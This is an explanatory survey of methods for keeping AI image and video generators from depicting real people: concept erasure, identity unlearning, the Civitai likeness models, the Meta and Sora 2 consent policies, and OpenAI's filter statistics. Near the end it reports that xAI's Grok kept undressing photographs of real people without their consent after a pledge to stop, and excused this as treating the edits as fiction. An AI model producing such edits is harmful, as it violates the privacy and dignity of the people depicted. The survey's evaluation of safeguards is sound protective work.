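| VideoEraser | Wan2.1-1.3B | 30 together | 88.6 → 19.8 | 90.8 → 74.5 |
| FADE | Wan2.1-1.3B | 30 together | 88.6 → 6.4 | 90.8 → 86.1 |

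Xu and colleagues used 100 prompts for each target, of the form "[name] is [action]", and Wang and colleagues used 200. VideoEraser did much worse when other researchers tested it than in its original paper, perhaps because the models, prompts or settings differed.

Wang and colleagues point out that VideoEraser cut detection of Trump to 3.00 per cent, the lowest of any method, but scored only 52.10 per cent on preserving other people. The first figure is for Trump alone, while the second appears to be an average over all five erasures, so it is fairer to compare averages for both. On average, VideoEraser left the target recognisable in 25 per cent of cases and scored 52.1 per cent on preservation, while EraseSAE left the target recognisable in 8 per cent and scored 58.6 per cent. EraseSAE still does better on both measures, but its preservation score comes from the same few people its features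 were chosen to tell apart.

The other two studies measured face-embedding similarity. Ye and colleagues tested erasing Angela Merkel, Obama, Trump, Joe Biden and Queen Elizabeth, with 30 prompts each. On HunyuanVideo, average similarity to the real person fell from 0.414 to 0.174 for the erased person and only from 0.414 to 0.380 for the others. Erasure affected the others more on CogVideoX-5B, where their average fell from 0.385 to 0.254. Erasing Biden from that model also removed most of the likeness of the other four, cutting their average from 0.40 to 0.15.

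Erasure also failed in cases the averages don't show. Biden's score on HunyuanVideo fell only from 0.399 to 0.299. Boddeti and colleagues found that ArcFace, the recogniser used here, wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a thousand at a threshold of 0.2125, so 0.299 would still count as a match at that threshold. The five-person average after erasure was 0.174, with a spread of 0.140. If that spread is a standard deviation and the scores follow a bell curve, about 39 per cent of them were still above 0.2125.

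*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested erasing the same five people from the newer Wan2.2-5B. Its method, CLEAR, puts a sparse autoencoder in the text encoder, at the layer where prompts with and without the target are easiest to separate. CLEAR reduced average similarity from 0.496 to 0.015, compared with 0.022 for T2VUnlearning. However, T2VUnlearning left Obama at 0.245, and negative scores for three other people offset most of that in the average. CLEAR's highest score was 0.081.

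Merkel's score was only 0.152 before any edit, so Wan2.2 hardly depicted her to begin with, and her low score afterwards isn't evidence that the erasure worked. On the older CogVideoX-2B, the average score after erasure was 0.180 with CLEAR and 0.114 with VideoEraser. Xie and colleagues scored only the erased people in these celebrity tests, so the results don't show how the edits affected depictions of anyone else. They call their face recogniser FaceNet but cite the ArcFace paper, so it's unclear what threshold a reader should apply.

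### A few very famous people

Apart from FADE's 30 celebrities, these studies erased at most ten different people, and Trump was a target in four of the five studies. Xu and colleagues chose people whom the GIPHY detector recognises easily in generated pictures. That makes a fall in detection easy to see, but the results may not apply to people whose faces the model has learned less well.

The clips were also short. Xu and colleagues generated 16 frames on AnimateDiff, and Ye and colleagues generated 17, which is about two seconds at 8 frames a second. In a longer clip, the person has more time to turn towards the camera, and the erased face may be more likely to reappear. Li and colleagues generated up to 81 frames and left longer clips to future work.

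FADE's result for 30 people is the strongest evidence that a developer can erase a list of people from a video model without ruining it for others. But each person's adapter takes nearly four hours to train on one graphics processor, so 10,000 people would take about four and a half years of processor time, though many processors could share the work. The adapters need little storage, at 1.15 megabytes per person. Training each adapter also uses prompts for everyone else on the list, and Li and colleagues have not yet tested adding people after release.

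VideoEraser, EraseSAE and CLEAR don't change the video model's weights, and FADE and T2VUnlearning rely on added parts, so all five suit a hosted service better than open weights. They also slow generation. VideoEraser makes it take 1.4 times as long, and EraseSAE nearly doubles the time on HunyuanVideo but adds almost nothing on CogVideoX-5B.

### One recognisable frame

Suppose a tester compares every frame of an 81-frame clip with a photograph of an erased actor. In 80 frames the similarity is 0.05, and in one, where he looks into the camera, it is 0.65. Then

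mean = (80 × 0.05 + 0.65) / 81 = 0.057

maximum = 0.65

With a match threshold of 0.5, the clip easily passes if judged by its mean score but fails if judged by its maximum. The maximum is the better guide to harm because someone can screenshot a single clear frame. One such frame raises the mean less in a longer clip. In a 17-frame clip, the same frame would give a mean of 0.085.

Li and colleagues call the difference between the maximum and the mean the reactivation gap, here 0.59. They measured it for objects, using a classifier's percentage confidence in each frame. FADE had a mean of 4.9 and a gap of 2.7, so its average peak was 7.6. When they removed the part that varies the strength by frame, the mean fell slightly, to 4.2, but the gap rose to 8.5, for an average peak of 12.7. A developer who looked only at the mean would have chosen the version with the higher average peak. Li and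 colleagues don't give the gap for the 30 celebrities, so readers can't tell from the 6.4 per cent whether the remaining recognitions were brief flashes or whole clips.

The maximum has a weakness too, because each extra frame adds another chance of a false match, just as each extra picture does when a tester keeps the best score from many. How much the risk grows depends on how similar neighbouring frames are, so testers can correct for it by scoring clips of unrelated people in the same way and setting the threshold from those clips' maximum scores.

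A tester should report the mean and maximum scores across frames, and the share of frames above the threshold. That share helps distinguish a brief likeness from one that lasts for seconds. Looking at the highest-scoring frames also helps, because blur or a half-turned head can distort a score in either direction.

### Voice and movement

None of these five studies tested whether viewers could recognise an erased person by voice, gait or gesture. Some of their measures even favour methods that keep such clues. Xu and colleagues present it as a strength that VideoEraser changes a celebrity's facial features while preserving the motion and background. Wang and colleagues use SSIM, which compares the edited clip with the original. A high score means most of the picture has stayed the same, possibly including the person's build, clothes and posture. If a singer is known for a particular dance,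 a clip that changes her face but keeps her costume and steps may still be a likeness of her.

A tester can check for this by hiding the face in the finished clip and asking the singer's friends whether it shows the singer, as with a disputed picture. The comparison clips should show other people of similar build doing the same dance, since viewers might otherwise name the singer from the dance alone.

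Sora 2 and some other video generators also produce speech, and erasing a face from the part of a model that generates frames does not guarantee that the voice is erased too, so the voice has to be tested separately. Speaker-recognition software can compare a generated voice with recordings of the real one, which requires a threshold and a false match rate, as in face recognition. People who know the person should also listen to the sound without the picture.

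## When the user supplies photographs of the person

Cleaning the training data or erasing a name from the model doesn't protect someone whose photograph a user uploads. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* that existing software can easily reconstruct people who weren't in a generator's training data. A private person is therefore as exposed as a film star. The system relies on a general ability to draw faces, which its developer can't remove without giving up portraits.

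### How a photograph carries a face into the generator

Seo and colleagues worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture in one pass. Given a photograph, a separate encoder finds the code that makes the generator reproduce it. Users can then edit the code to change the picture while keeping the person recognisable.

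Some diffusion models take a face embedding instead. One is Arc2Face, a face generator built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *PIU* (Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The face recogniser ArcFace turns the photograph into 512 numbers. The software pads this list with zeros to 768 entries, the length of a token's embedding, and inserts it into the fixed prompt "photo of a person" as though it were a word before "person". The text encoder processes this prompt, and the denoising network receives the encoder's output through cross-attention.

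Portrait tools such as FastComposer and PhotoMaker use a general image encoder, so their embeddings encode more than the person's identity. The user's text sets the scene, and the embedding keeps the face close to the one in the photograph.

These systems have no word for the person that a developer could delete. Two photographs of the same woman give slightly different lists of numbers, so identity unlearning has to cover the lists from every possible photograph of her, including ones the developer has never seen.

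### GUIDE: starting from one photograph

Seo and colleagues were the first to set themselves this task. Their method, GUIDE, changes a GAN's weights so that the code for one photograph produces a different face. The average face is an obvious replacement, but someone who already looks fairly average might still be recognisable. GUIDE therefore continues past the average to a point on the far side:

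replacement = average − d × (person − average) / length of (person − average)

Seo and colleagues set d at 30. Suppose codes have two entries, the average is (0, 0) and the person is at (3, 4), a distance of 5. The replacement is then (−18, −24). A person at (0.3, 0.4), a tenth as far from the average, gets the same replacement, so an average-looking face ends up just as far from the average, on the opposite side, as a more distinctive one.

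Training also changes the faces generated from codes near the person's own, so that the edit covers other photographs of them, and penalises changes to faces generated from random codes. Seo and colleagues compared faces generated from the same codes before and after the edit. Average similarity was 0.03 for the photograph used in training and 0.17 for other photographs of the same people. When training used the plain average face instead, the figures were 0.12 and 0.28.

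The 0.17 figure matters more, because a user can choose any photograph. The scores had a spread of 0.08, so if they follow a bell curve, about one in six was above 0.25. Seo and colleagues don't state how many people they tested. They measured the effect on everyone else only with FID, which compares whole sets of pictures, so the results don't show how well the model still depicts any individual it was meant to retain.

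GUIDE removes one person at a time. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that when GUIDE was used on several people, the faces it was meant to keep began to drift towards the average. SUGAR's own method learns a separate replacement for each person and removed up to 200 people. The paper also warns that if erased people are replaced with a telltale output, such as noise or an average face, an observer can detect it. A stranger with a photograph might then be able to find out whether the person in it had asked to be removed.

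### PIU: replacing one face with another

PIU, published in May 2026, adapts the ESD method to Arc2Face. ESD steers the model away from a name, relative to what it would draw with no prompt. PIU uses the face embedding of another person, the anchor, in place of the empty prompt:

training target = ε(x, anchor) − η × [ε(x, person) − ε(x, anchor)]

Suppose the original model estimates noise of 0.8 for the person and 0.6 for the anchor at one point in the picture. With η = 0, the edited model is trained to output 0.6, which copies the anchor. With η = 1, it is trained to output 0.4, which goes past the anchor's value and further from the person's. In a trial on ten people, average similarity to the erased person was still 0.56 with η = 0, but fell to 0.34 with η = 1. Higher values of η erased more but made the pictures worse.

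Each training step uses random blends of the person's embeddings, so that the edit covers a region and not just a few points. A second term keeps the model's estimates for other people close to what they were before the edit. The edit changes 4.29 per cent of the model's weights.

Cancino Estrada and colleagues tested erasure on 50 people, removing each one separately from the unedited model. Average similarity to the erased person fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while the average for retained people fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. An adapted version of UCE, which recalculates weights directly, reduced the erased person's average only to 0.59.

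Whether 0.31 counts as success depends on the comparison. At the ArcFace threshold of 0.2125 that Boddeti and colleagues measured, the average picture would still be a match. But in the photographs used to test PIU, the closest picture of a different person typically scored about 0.25, and another picture of the same person about 0.8. By the software's measure, the face in the new pictures is something like a close lookalike of the erased person. The study did not test whether that person's friends would agree.

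All 50 people came from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs that Arc2Face's developers used for training. The researchers chose it so that a low score would reflect erasure rather than a failure to draw unfamiliar faces. The test therefore doesn't cover private people, who have the most to gain from erasure, when the model has never seen them.

### Whose face appears instead

PIU's anchors are also real people. The researchers picked them at random from people whose similarity to the erased person was about 0.2, which was high enough to keep the pictures realistic and low enough to change the identity.

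Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, examined how this choice affects the result. Tok's reimplementation of PIU did not reach a usable balance between erasing one person and retaining others, though Tok says the reimplementation itself may be the cause. Tok instead trained a small adapter that changes the embedding before it enters Arc2Face. The test covered 30 people with unusually close lookalikes, and the replacement was always one of each person's three nearest neighbours. A recogniser still identified the erased person in an average of 52 per cent of pictures when the replacement was the nearest neighbour, and in none when it was the least similar of the three. Retained people were recognisable in about 89 per cent of their pictures with either replacement.

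Part of this difference may arise because some of the nearest replacements were the erased celebrity under a second label, so the edit replaced her with herself. The nearest replacements had an average similarity of 0.87 to the erased person, while the middle ones had only 0.34. Cancino Estrada and colleagues report that two CelebA-HQ photographs with a similarity above 0.6 almost always show the same person. Tok used CelebA, the larger collection behind CelebA-HQ, and compared averages of several photographs, which tend to score higher than single ones, but 0.87 is still high enough to suggest such duplicates. A maker should check for them before choosing a replacement.

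The edits that worked replaced the erased person with another identifiable person. With the least similar replacements, the recogniser identified the replacement person in all 710 pictures that contained a detectable face, so anyone who uploaded the erased person's photograph would have received a good likeness of somebody else. Tok warns that this may transfer the risk of misuse to the second person, and recommends using synthetic faces or people who have agreed to serve as replacements. A maker that promises to show people only with their consent has to follow that advice, because using anyone else as a replacement would break the promise.

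### IREU: changing only the encoder

In *IREU* (June 2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang retrain the image encoder, the part that processes the photograph, and leave the diffusion model unchanged. Their method is for portrait tools like FastComposer.

The first attempt pushed the encoder's whole output for the erased person away from its original value. This stopped the tool from depicting that person, but it also made pictures of other people less accurate. With five people erased, the average similarity between photographs of people who were not erased and the pictures generated from them was 0.01, so the tool could no longer depict anyone accurately.

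IREU limits the change to the part of the embedding that reflects identity. Face-swapping software puts another face into the person's photograph, leaving the rest of the picture much as it was. The difference between the two embeddings shows which entries respond to identity. The method keeps the 40 per cent of entries that differ most and calculates

new embedding = old embedding + α × (difference on those entries)

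Suppose the original photograph gives the embedding (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the swapped one gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1). The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.1, −0.3 and 0, so the method keeps the first and fourth entries. With α = 1, the new embedding is (1.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1). The researchers used α = 100, which produces a far larger shift. The encoder then learns to output the new embedding for the erased person and its usual embedding for everyone else. The shift moves the embedding away from that of the borrowed face, so the method does not deliberately make the erased person look like the face's owner.

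The tests covered the erasure of one person and of five people together:

| | One person | Five people |
|---|---|---|
| Erased people, photograph used in training | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Erased people, other photographs | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Retained people, compared with their photographs | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Retained people, compared with pictures before the edit | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Shi and colleagues also showed 54 participants pairs of pictures from before and after the edit. The participants judged that the pairs showed the same person in 7 per cent of cases when one person had been erased and 12.5 per cent when five had been. As with GUIDE, erasure was weaker on photographs that the developer had not used. Both studies used CurricularFace as the recogniser, but the GUIDE tests compared generated pictures with each other and the IREU tests compared them with the original photographs, so the similar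 figures of 0.17 and 0.15 don't show that the methods work equally well.

A maker can move the edited encoder to another generator that uses the same original encoder. In PhotoMaker, without further training, the edited encoder produced pictures whose similarity to those made before the edit was 0.14 for erased people and 0.84 for retained people. A company with several portrait products would therefore not have to repeat the work for each. The method requires the company to control which encoder runs, so it suits a hosted service and offers little once the model is public. Five people is also a very small list, and training the encoder to erase five took twelve times as many steps as training it to erase one.

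### Handing over a face to have it removed

Someone who wants a maker to stop its generator from depicting her has to give the maker photographs of herself. GUIDE and IREU each need one photograph. PIU had about 15 photographs per person and used roughly ten of them (65 per cent) for the edit. It kept the rest for testing, which a careful maker would also want to do.

A celebrity gives up very little by sending ten photographs to a company, because the company could find thousands anyway, but a private person may be giving a company she distrusts its first usable record of her face. She would also have to send photographs and prove her identity to every other company that offers such a service, including ones she has never heard of.

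Sending only one picture limits what she discloses, but the results for GUIDE and IREU suggest that it also weakens the protection for her other photographs. The company would need her pictures again when it released a model with a new encoder. It could keep them on file for that purpose, or delete them after the edit and ask for them again.

Removal on request leaves people who never ask exposed, and the largest of these tests removed 200 people. It therefore works best for someone who already knows that a particular service is being used against her. A rule that requires consent first, such as the one OpenAI announced for Sora 2, covers people without their having to ask, though the company still has to find a way to enforce it.

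### Personalised models on Civitai

Edits to a hosted encoder or generator have no effect when users fine-tune an open-weight model on one person's photographs and share the result. The scale of this practice is visible on the website Civitai, where people publish their own versions of image models.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, the Oxford Internet Institute's 2025 study, found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. The models came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had uploaded only one, while one account had uploaded 975.

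The tag covered people few would call celebrities. More than 1,000 models also had a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The researchers hand-labelled a separate sample from Civitai and the model library Hugging Face and found 2,083 models of identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. They found no mention of consent in the descriptions they examined.

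These figures are a rough measure of harm. Uploaders chose the tags, and one person may download a model many times. The researchers chose not to generate pictures for ethical reasons, so they did not test how good the likenesses were. The study also did not cover what people share privately. A second study of Civitai, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, drew on more than 230,000 models and 40 million images and also found a significant number of models intended to mimic real people.

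The hand-labelled sample also shows that a model's poor ability to draw particular people's faces provides little protection. Alper and colleagues found that FLUX.1 models draw some celebrities poorly. Yet 29 per cent of the Flux versions in the sample depicted identifiable people, compared with 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion versions. Users may have been adding faces that Flux had not learned, or they may have preferred its better pictures.

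At the time of the study, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people on its site but did not clearly ban the models that could produce them. Within weeks, it committed to removing all deepfakes of identifiable people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) reported this in a note added on 27 May 2025 to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the announcement of their study. They wrote that all 35,000 models in the study would be removed once Civitai had carried out the change.

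The note records only a commitment to removal. An auditor could check whether Civitai followed through by searching the site for the models in the study and for new uploads under other tags, since a ban gives uploaders a reason to stop labelling their work "Celebrity". Civitai had some experience with enforcement. It had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material, and the Oxford researchers found no models designed for photorealistic pictures of minors.

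Removing a ready-made model of a particular woman makes it harder for a casual user to find one. People who have already downloaded the model still have their copies, and removal doesn't stop someone with her photographs from making another.

### Consent by default at Meta

In July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, a hosted image generator that let users depict other people without having to find a photograph of them. Users could mention any adult's public Instagram account to include that person's likeness in a picture. Account holders were included unless they opted out, and Meta did not notify them when someone generated a picture of them, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*.

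The campaign group Public Citizen called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA asked Meta to get people's consent first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. Meta replied that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people, but this doesn't address the complaint about consent.

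An opt-out protects only people who know about it and act in time. It may also not work as they expect. Kanchwala (2026), in *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s AI Image Tool*, writes that some users reported the setting switching itself back on, though these are individual reports. Many public accounts also contain pictures of friends and children, who can't change the account holder's settings.

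Opting out of Meta's feature was easier than identity unlearning in that account holders didn't have to send in a picture. Meta already had their photographs and knew which account each belonged to, so they could opt out by changing a setting.

Meta removed the feature on Friday 10 July (Lindsay, 2026, *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*), after it had been available for three days (Stan, 2026, *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*). In a statement quoted in *Meta muzzles Muse* (AdNews, 2026), Meta said it had intended to offer a creative tool and give people control over the use of their public content. It conceded that the feature had "missed the mark" and said it was no longer available.

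*Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images* (Moon, 2026) describes the removal of a single capability, generating pictures of a public account by mentioning it. The quoted statement does not mention photographs that users upload or promise to ask for consent before offering something similar. As before the launch, a user who wants to depict someone with a public account has to find a photograph first. That step may discourage someone acting on a whim, but it is a small obstacle to anyone with a particular person in mind.

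### Altering one's own photographs

People can also try to protect themselves before anyone uploads their pictures. Researchers have developed tools that intend to disrupt generators by making changes to a photograph that are too small for viewers to notice. People who use these tools don't have to trust a generator's maker or send it anything.

Shi and colleagues object that the approach works only if every photograph of the person is protected, which is unrealistic. Pictures already in circulation aren't protected, and neither are pictures taken secretly. Some portrait tools need only one photograph, so anyone who finds a single unprotected picture can still generate images of the person.

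The alteration is also fixed when she posts the picture, while developers keep releasing new generators, and nobody can update the copies that other people have saved. A tool that works well against today's generators may therefore fail against next year's. It may still stop a casual user who takes the latest picture from her profile and gives up when the result looks wrong. That makes it worth using for a private person if it is little trouble, but it isn't a reason to post more pictures.

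## Filtering requests and results in a hosted service

When someone uploads an unprotected photograph to a hosted service, or types a name that its model has learned, the maker can still refuse the request or withhold the result. Filters that do this do not change the model's weights, so the maker can correct a mistake without retraining it.

### One request through the filters

OpenAI published a description of its filters for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026. Suppose a user uploads a holiday photograph of a colleague and types "make it look as if the police are arresting her".

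Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies, and the service refuses it if the model finds a violation. The text alone may not make clear who would be depicted, since "her" could mean a colleague, a cartoon character or the user herself.

If the request passes, OpenAI's safety monitor examines it. The monitor is a second model that handles both text and pictures and was trained on OpenAI's content policies. It considers the upload and the prompt together, which matters here because neither is alarming alone. The photograph shows a woman on a beach, and the prompt could describe a scene in a film. Together they suggest that the user wants false evidence against a real person. If the monitor finds a violation, generation stops.

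If the request is allowed, the generator draws the picture, and the monitor examines it before the user sees it. This check can catch content that the request did not reveal, such as unrequested nudity. But the picture alone may not show what it is meant to depict, since a realistic image of a woman in handcuffs could represent a real arrest or a scene from a television drama.

Training the generator itself can also help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the "thinking" mode of the previous version to turn a forbidden request into a harmless one. If asked to show a real woman being arrested, for example, the model might draw an invented woman instead.

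These steps don't establish who the woman is or whether she agreed. OpenAI's rules forbid users from editing her picture without her explicit consent, but the service has only the user's word that she gave it. The filters have to classify the scene by whether it looks harmful instead.

### What each check can catch

| Route to a real face | Check on the words | Check on the upload | Check on the finished picture |
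|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the prompt | Can catch names that the software associates with real people | Nothing to check | Can catch a face that the software recognises |
| Description without a name | Can catch a well-known office or role | Nothing to check | Can catch a face that the software recognises |
| Reference photograph | Can catch harmful wording | Can detect a person, but not their consent | Can compare the result with the upload |
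| Chance resemblance | Nothing to catch | Nothing to check | Can catch only people whose faces the maker has on file |

A language model checks the wording of requests better than a list of banned names does, because it can handle alternative spellings and identify whom "the president of France" refers to. It can't tell whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a neighbour or to a character in a short story. This is usually harmless, since the generator hasn't learned the neighbour's face either and will invent one. The people at risk are those, such as some little-known actors, whose faces the generator has learned but whose names the language model doesn't recognise as those of real people.

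Software needs some record of a person's face to identify that person in a finished image. OpenAI's description of the Images 2.5 filters does not mention face matching. The monitor may recognise some very famous faces from its training, but it has no way to recognise an ordinary person, such as a dental nurse.

A maker could add face matching fairly easily for two of the routes. If the user uploads a photograph, the service already has the picture it needs for comparison, and if the prompt names someone on a protected list, it can retrieve that person's record. Each case takes a single comparison, which good recognisers do well.

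The other two routes require searching a gallery, a stored collection of many people's face embeddings. False matches grow with the size of the gallery, so a filter using a gallery of many millions of people would block nearly every face, even with a strict threshold.

### The privacy cost of a gallery

A gallery also puts the people in it at risk. Arc2Face, the portrait generator that PIU's developers edited, can draw a person from a face embedding alone. Anyone who stole a gallery of compatible embeddings could therefore generate pictures of everyone in it, even if the original photographs had been deleted.

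The maker could build a gallery of celebrities from published photographs, but private people would have to send in their own photographs, as they do for identity unlearning. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, so a maker serving Europeans would generally need explicit consent or another narrow legal ground to use such data.

People outside the gallery lose some privacy as well. To find the few pictures that show a protected person, the service has to compute an embedding for every face in every result, and perhaps in every upload. Those faces include friends and children in the background of holiday photographs. If the maker keeps the results of these searches, it has a record of who appears in whose pictures. It can reduce this risk by deleting unmatched embeddings as soon as the search ends, though outsiders would find this hard to check.

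A sensible compromise is to keep a small gallery of people who have asked to be in it, and to make a single face comparison when a request names someone or includes an uploaded image. This would do almost nothing to prevent outputs that resemble a real person by chance.

### How much a second check adds

In April 2026, OpenAI tested how many policy-violating pictures from Images 2.0 two checks would stop, separately and together. The company generated pictures from prompts designed to provoke violations of any of its policies. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to identify violations.

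| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated policy | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

If the two checks failed independently, the share that both missed in standard mode would be

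(1 − 0.873) × (1 − 0.772) = 0.029

or about 20 of the 685 pictures. Both checks actually missed 27. In thinking mode the same calculation gives 12.1 per cent, very close to the 12.5 per cent that OpenAI measured. The two checks therefore make largely different mistakes, which is why using both helps so much.

Undetected violations made up about 0.9 per cent of all pictures generated in standard mode and 0.8 per cent in thinking mode. The rates are similar, despite thinking mode's worse figure in the last row, because thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures.

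These results cover all the content OpenAI forbids, including violence and sexual content. For likenesses of real people, the checks on requests and outputs probably fail together more often. If the software doesn't associate a local politician's name with a real person, it probably won't recognise her face either. The automated grader may have the same weakness, in which case it would miss that a compromising picture of her shows a real person.

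### The published rates for Images 2.5

OpenAI tested the whole Images 2.5 system on another set of provocative prompts. This new version has two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. The table gives percentages of prompts.

| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 77.0 | 79.4 | 75.2 |
| Unsafe, blocked | 21.9 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| Unsafe, shown to the user | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.64 |
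| Unsafe and shown, sexual prompts only | 0.52 | 1.04 | 2.07 |
| Unsafe and shown, "other" prompts only | 1.64 | 1.53 | 2.08 |

The new models have lower rates of unsafe pictures shown, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Their increases in safe pictures overall are significant, which suggests that the models now produce more harmless results before any filter acts. Among the cases that remain after excluding safe pictures, the filters let through 4.7 per cent for Sunburst (1.09 / (21.9 + 1.09)), 6.8 per cent for Flare and 6.6 per cent for Images 2.0. Flare's lower overall rate of unsafe pictures is therefore not evidence of better filtering.

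The measured rate of unsafe pictures depends at least as much on the test as on the model. Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 1.64 per cent of prompts here, but in April about 0.9 per cent of its standard-mode pictures were violations that escaped both checks.

OpenAI gives no separate rate for real people. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in the "other" category, along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards and requests based on images. The percentages for that category are consistent with 15, 14 and 19 failures among 914 prompts. If 100 of those prompts concerned real people, Sunburst's failure rate for them could be anything from 0 to 15 per cent.

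Even a separate rate would not show how often the service depicts real people, because OpenAI now allows many such pictures. For example, a picture of a recognisable film star waiting for a bus would count as safe. The test measures compliance with OpenAI's policy, so a buyer who wants no likenesses at all needs a different test.

The filters should work well against casual users. Determined users can try many times, but a hosted service can respond to the pattern of their requests as well as to each one. For Sora 2, OpenAI used software and human reviewers to look for repeated misuse, and penalized offenders.

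### Sora 2's consent feature

OpenAI made a much stricter promise for Sora 2, which it launched with a social video app on 30 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not generate public figures from text, and the service was to block videos of any other real person who had not consented. OpenAI also restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people and did not allow video uploads.

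People consented to being depicted through a feature called cameo, which OpenAI later renamed characters. Users recorded their appearance and voice, then decided who could put them in videos. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that users could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video that included them, including drafts made by other people. Stricter settings limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance.

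Letting people decide who can use a character based on them avoids much of the difficulty of recognising faces. If a user asks for a friend's character, the software only has to check whether the friend has given that user permission. The friend also has a chance to notice misuse, which someone depicted by an ordinary generator may never get. However, withdrawing permission doesn't remove videos that other people have already saved.

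Blocking everyone who has not consented is much harder, and the system card does not explain how the software was meant to recognise them. OpenAI did publish some results for its harmful-content filters, which it tested by running thousands of provocative prompts through a version of the model without the usual refusals. For sexual content that used someone's likeness, the filters blocked 98.40 per cent of unsafe videos and allowed 97.60 per cent of harmless ones. Without a likeness, the figures were 96.04 and 96.20 per cent.

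The 98.40 per cent figure is a detection rate for sexual content. It does not cover otherwise harmless videos of people who never agreed to appear in them, which the launch rule also forbade and which soon caused trouble.

### Bryan Cranston and Martin Luther King

During the invitation-only release of Sora 2, users generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI address AI likeness issue in Sora 2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's policy had required people to opt in from the start, and that the company expressed regret and strengthened its safeguards. On 20 October 2025, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and leading talent agencies issued a joint statement, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

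The filters that OpenAI describes scan transcripts of the generated speech. A transcript contains the words but not the sound, so these filters can catch a threat or a slur but not an imitation of an actor's voice, unless the words themselves identify him. OpenAI says that it also blocked attempts to generate music imitating living artists, but catching an imitation in ordinary speech would require speaker recognition or a check on whom the user asked for.

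Users also made videos of dead people, including some of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter, Bernice King, considered demeaning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that OpenAI paused depictions of him in October 2025 and announced stronger safeguards for historical figures. The company acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting such figures, but said families should ultimately control how their relatives' likenesses are used. Estates could ask OpenAI to exclude someone.

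Living people therefore had to opt in before Sora could depict them, while dead people could be depicted until somebody objected. This favours people with an organised estate, and a murder victim whose parents have never heard of Sora is no better protected than before. Quiroz-Gutierrez also found it unclear how OpenAI would distinguish public figures from historical ones, or whether families would have to apply case by case.

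In March 2026 OpenAI relaxed its rule on uploads to let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they stated that those people had consented. It applied stricter filters to these videos than to characters.

### What became of Sora

A day after publishing that change, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the closing dates as 26 April 2026 for the app and website and 24 September for the API, which other companies' software used to access the model.

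The failures over likeness do not seem to have caused Sora's closure. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) points to how much scarce computing power Sora used. But MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says that the restrictions on celebrities "killed some of the interest" in the app, which had reached a million downloads in about ten days. The novelty may also have worn off, so this is only weak evidence that strict rules drive users away.

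Sora may return. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that makes film production tools. The two sides had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights. If it does, it will need its own filters and consent records, since these are separate from the weights.

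### Grok and the editing of real photographs

In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 resulting images of child sexual abuse. Adults were targets too. In December, the detection company Copyleaks estimated that Grok was producing about one nonconsensual sexualised image every minute.

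On 14 January 2026, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on its network from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction was to apply worldwide, including to paying subscribers.

On 26 January, CBS News tested the feature on a photograph of one of its reporters, with the reporter's consent. Its article *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* reports that the edit still worked, both for verified users on X and in the free standalone Grok app. The testers used a device in Britain and connections that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States. One test can't establish a failure rate, but it contradicts a pledge that covers all users.

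The chatbot told CBS that it did not know who was in the photograph and so treated the edit as fiction. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of how its filters work, but a filter that did work this way would protect only people the software recognises.

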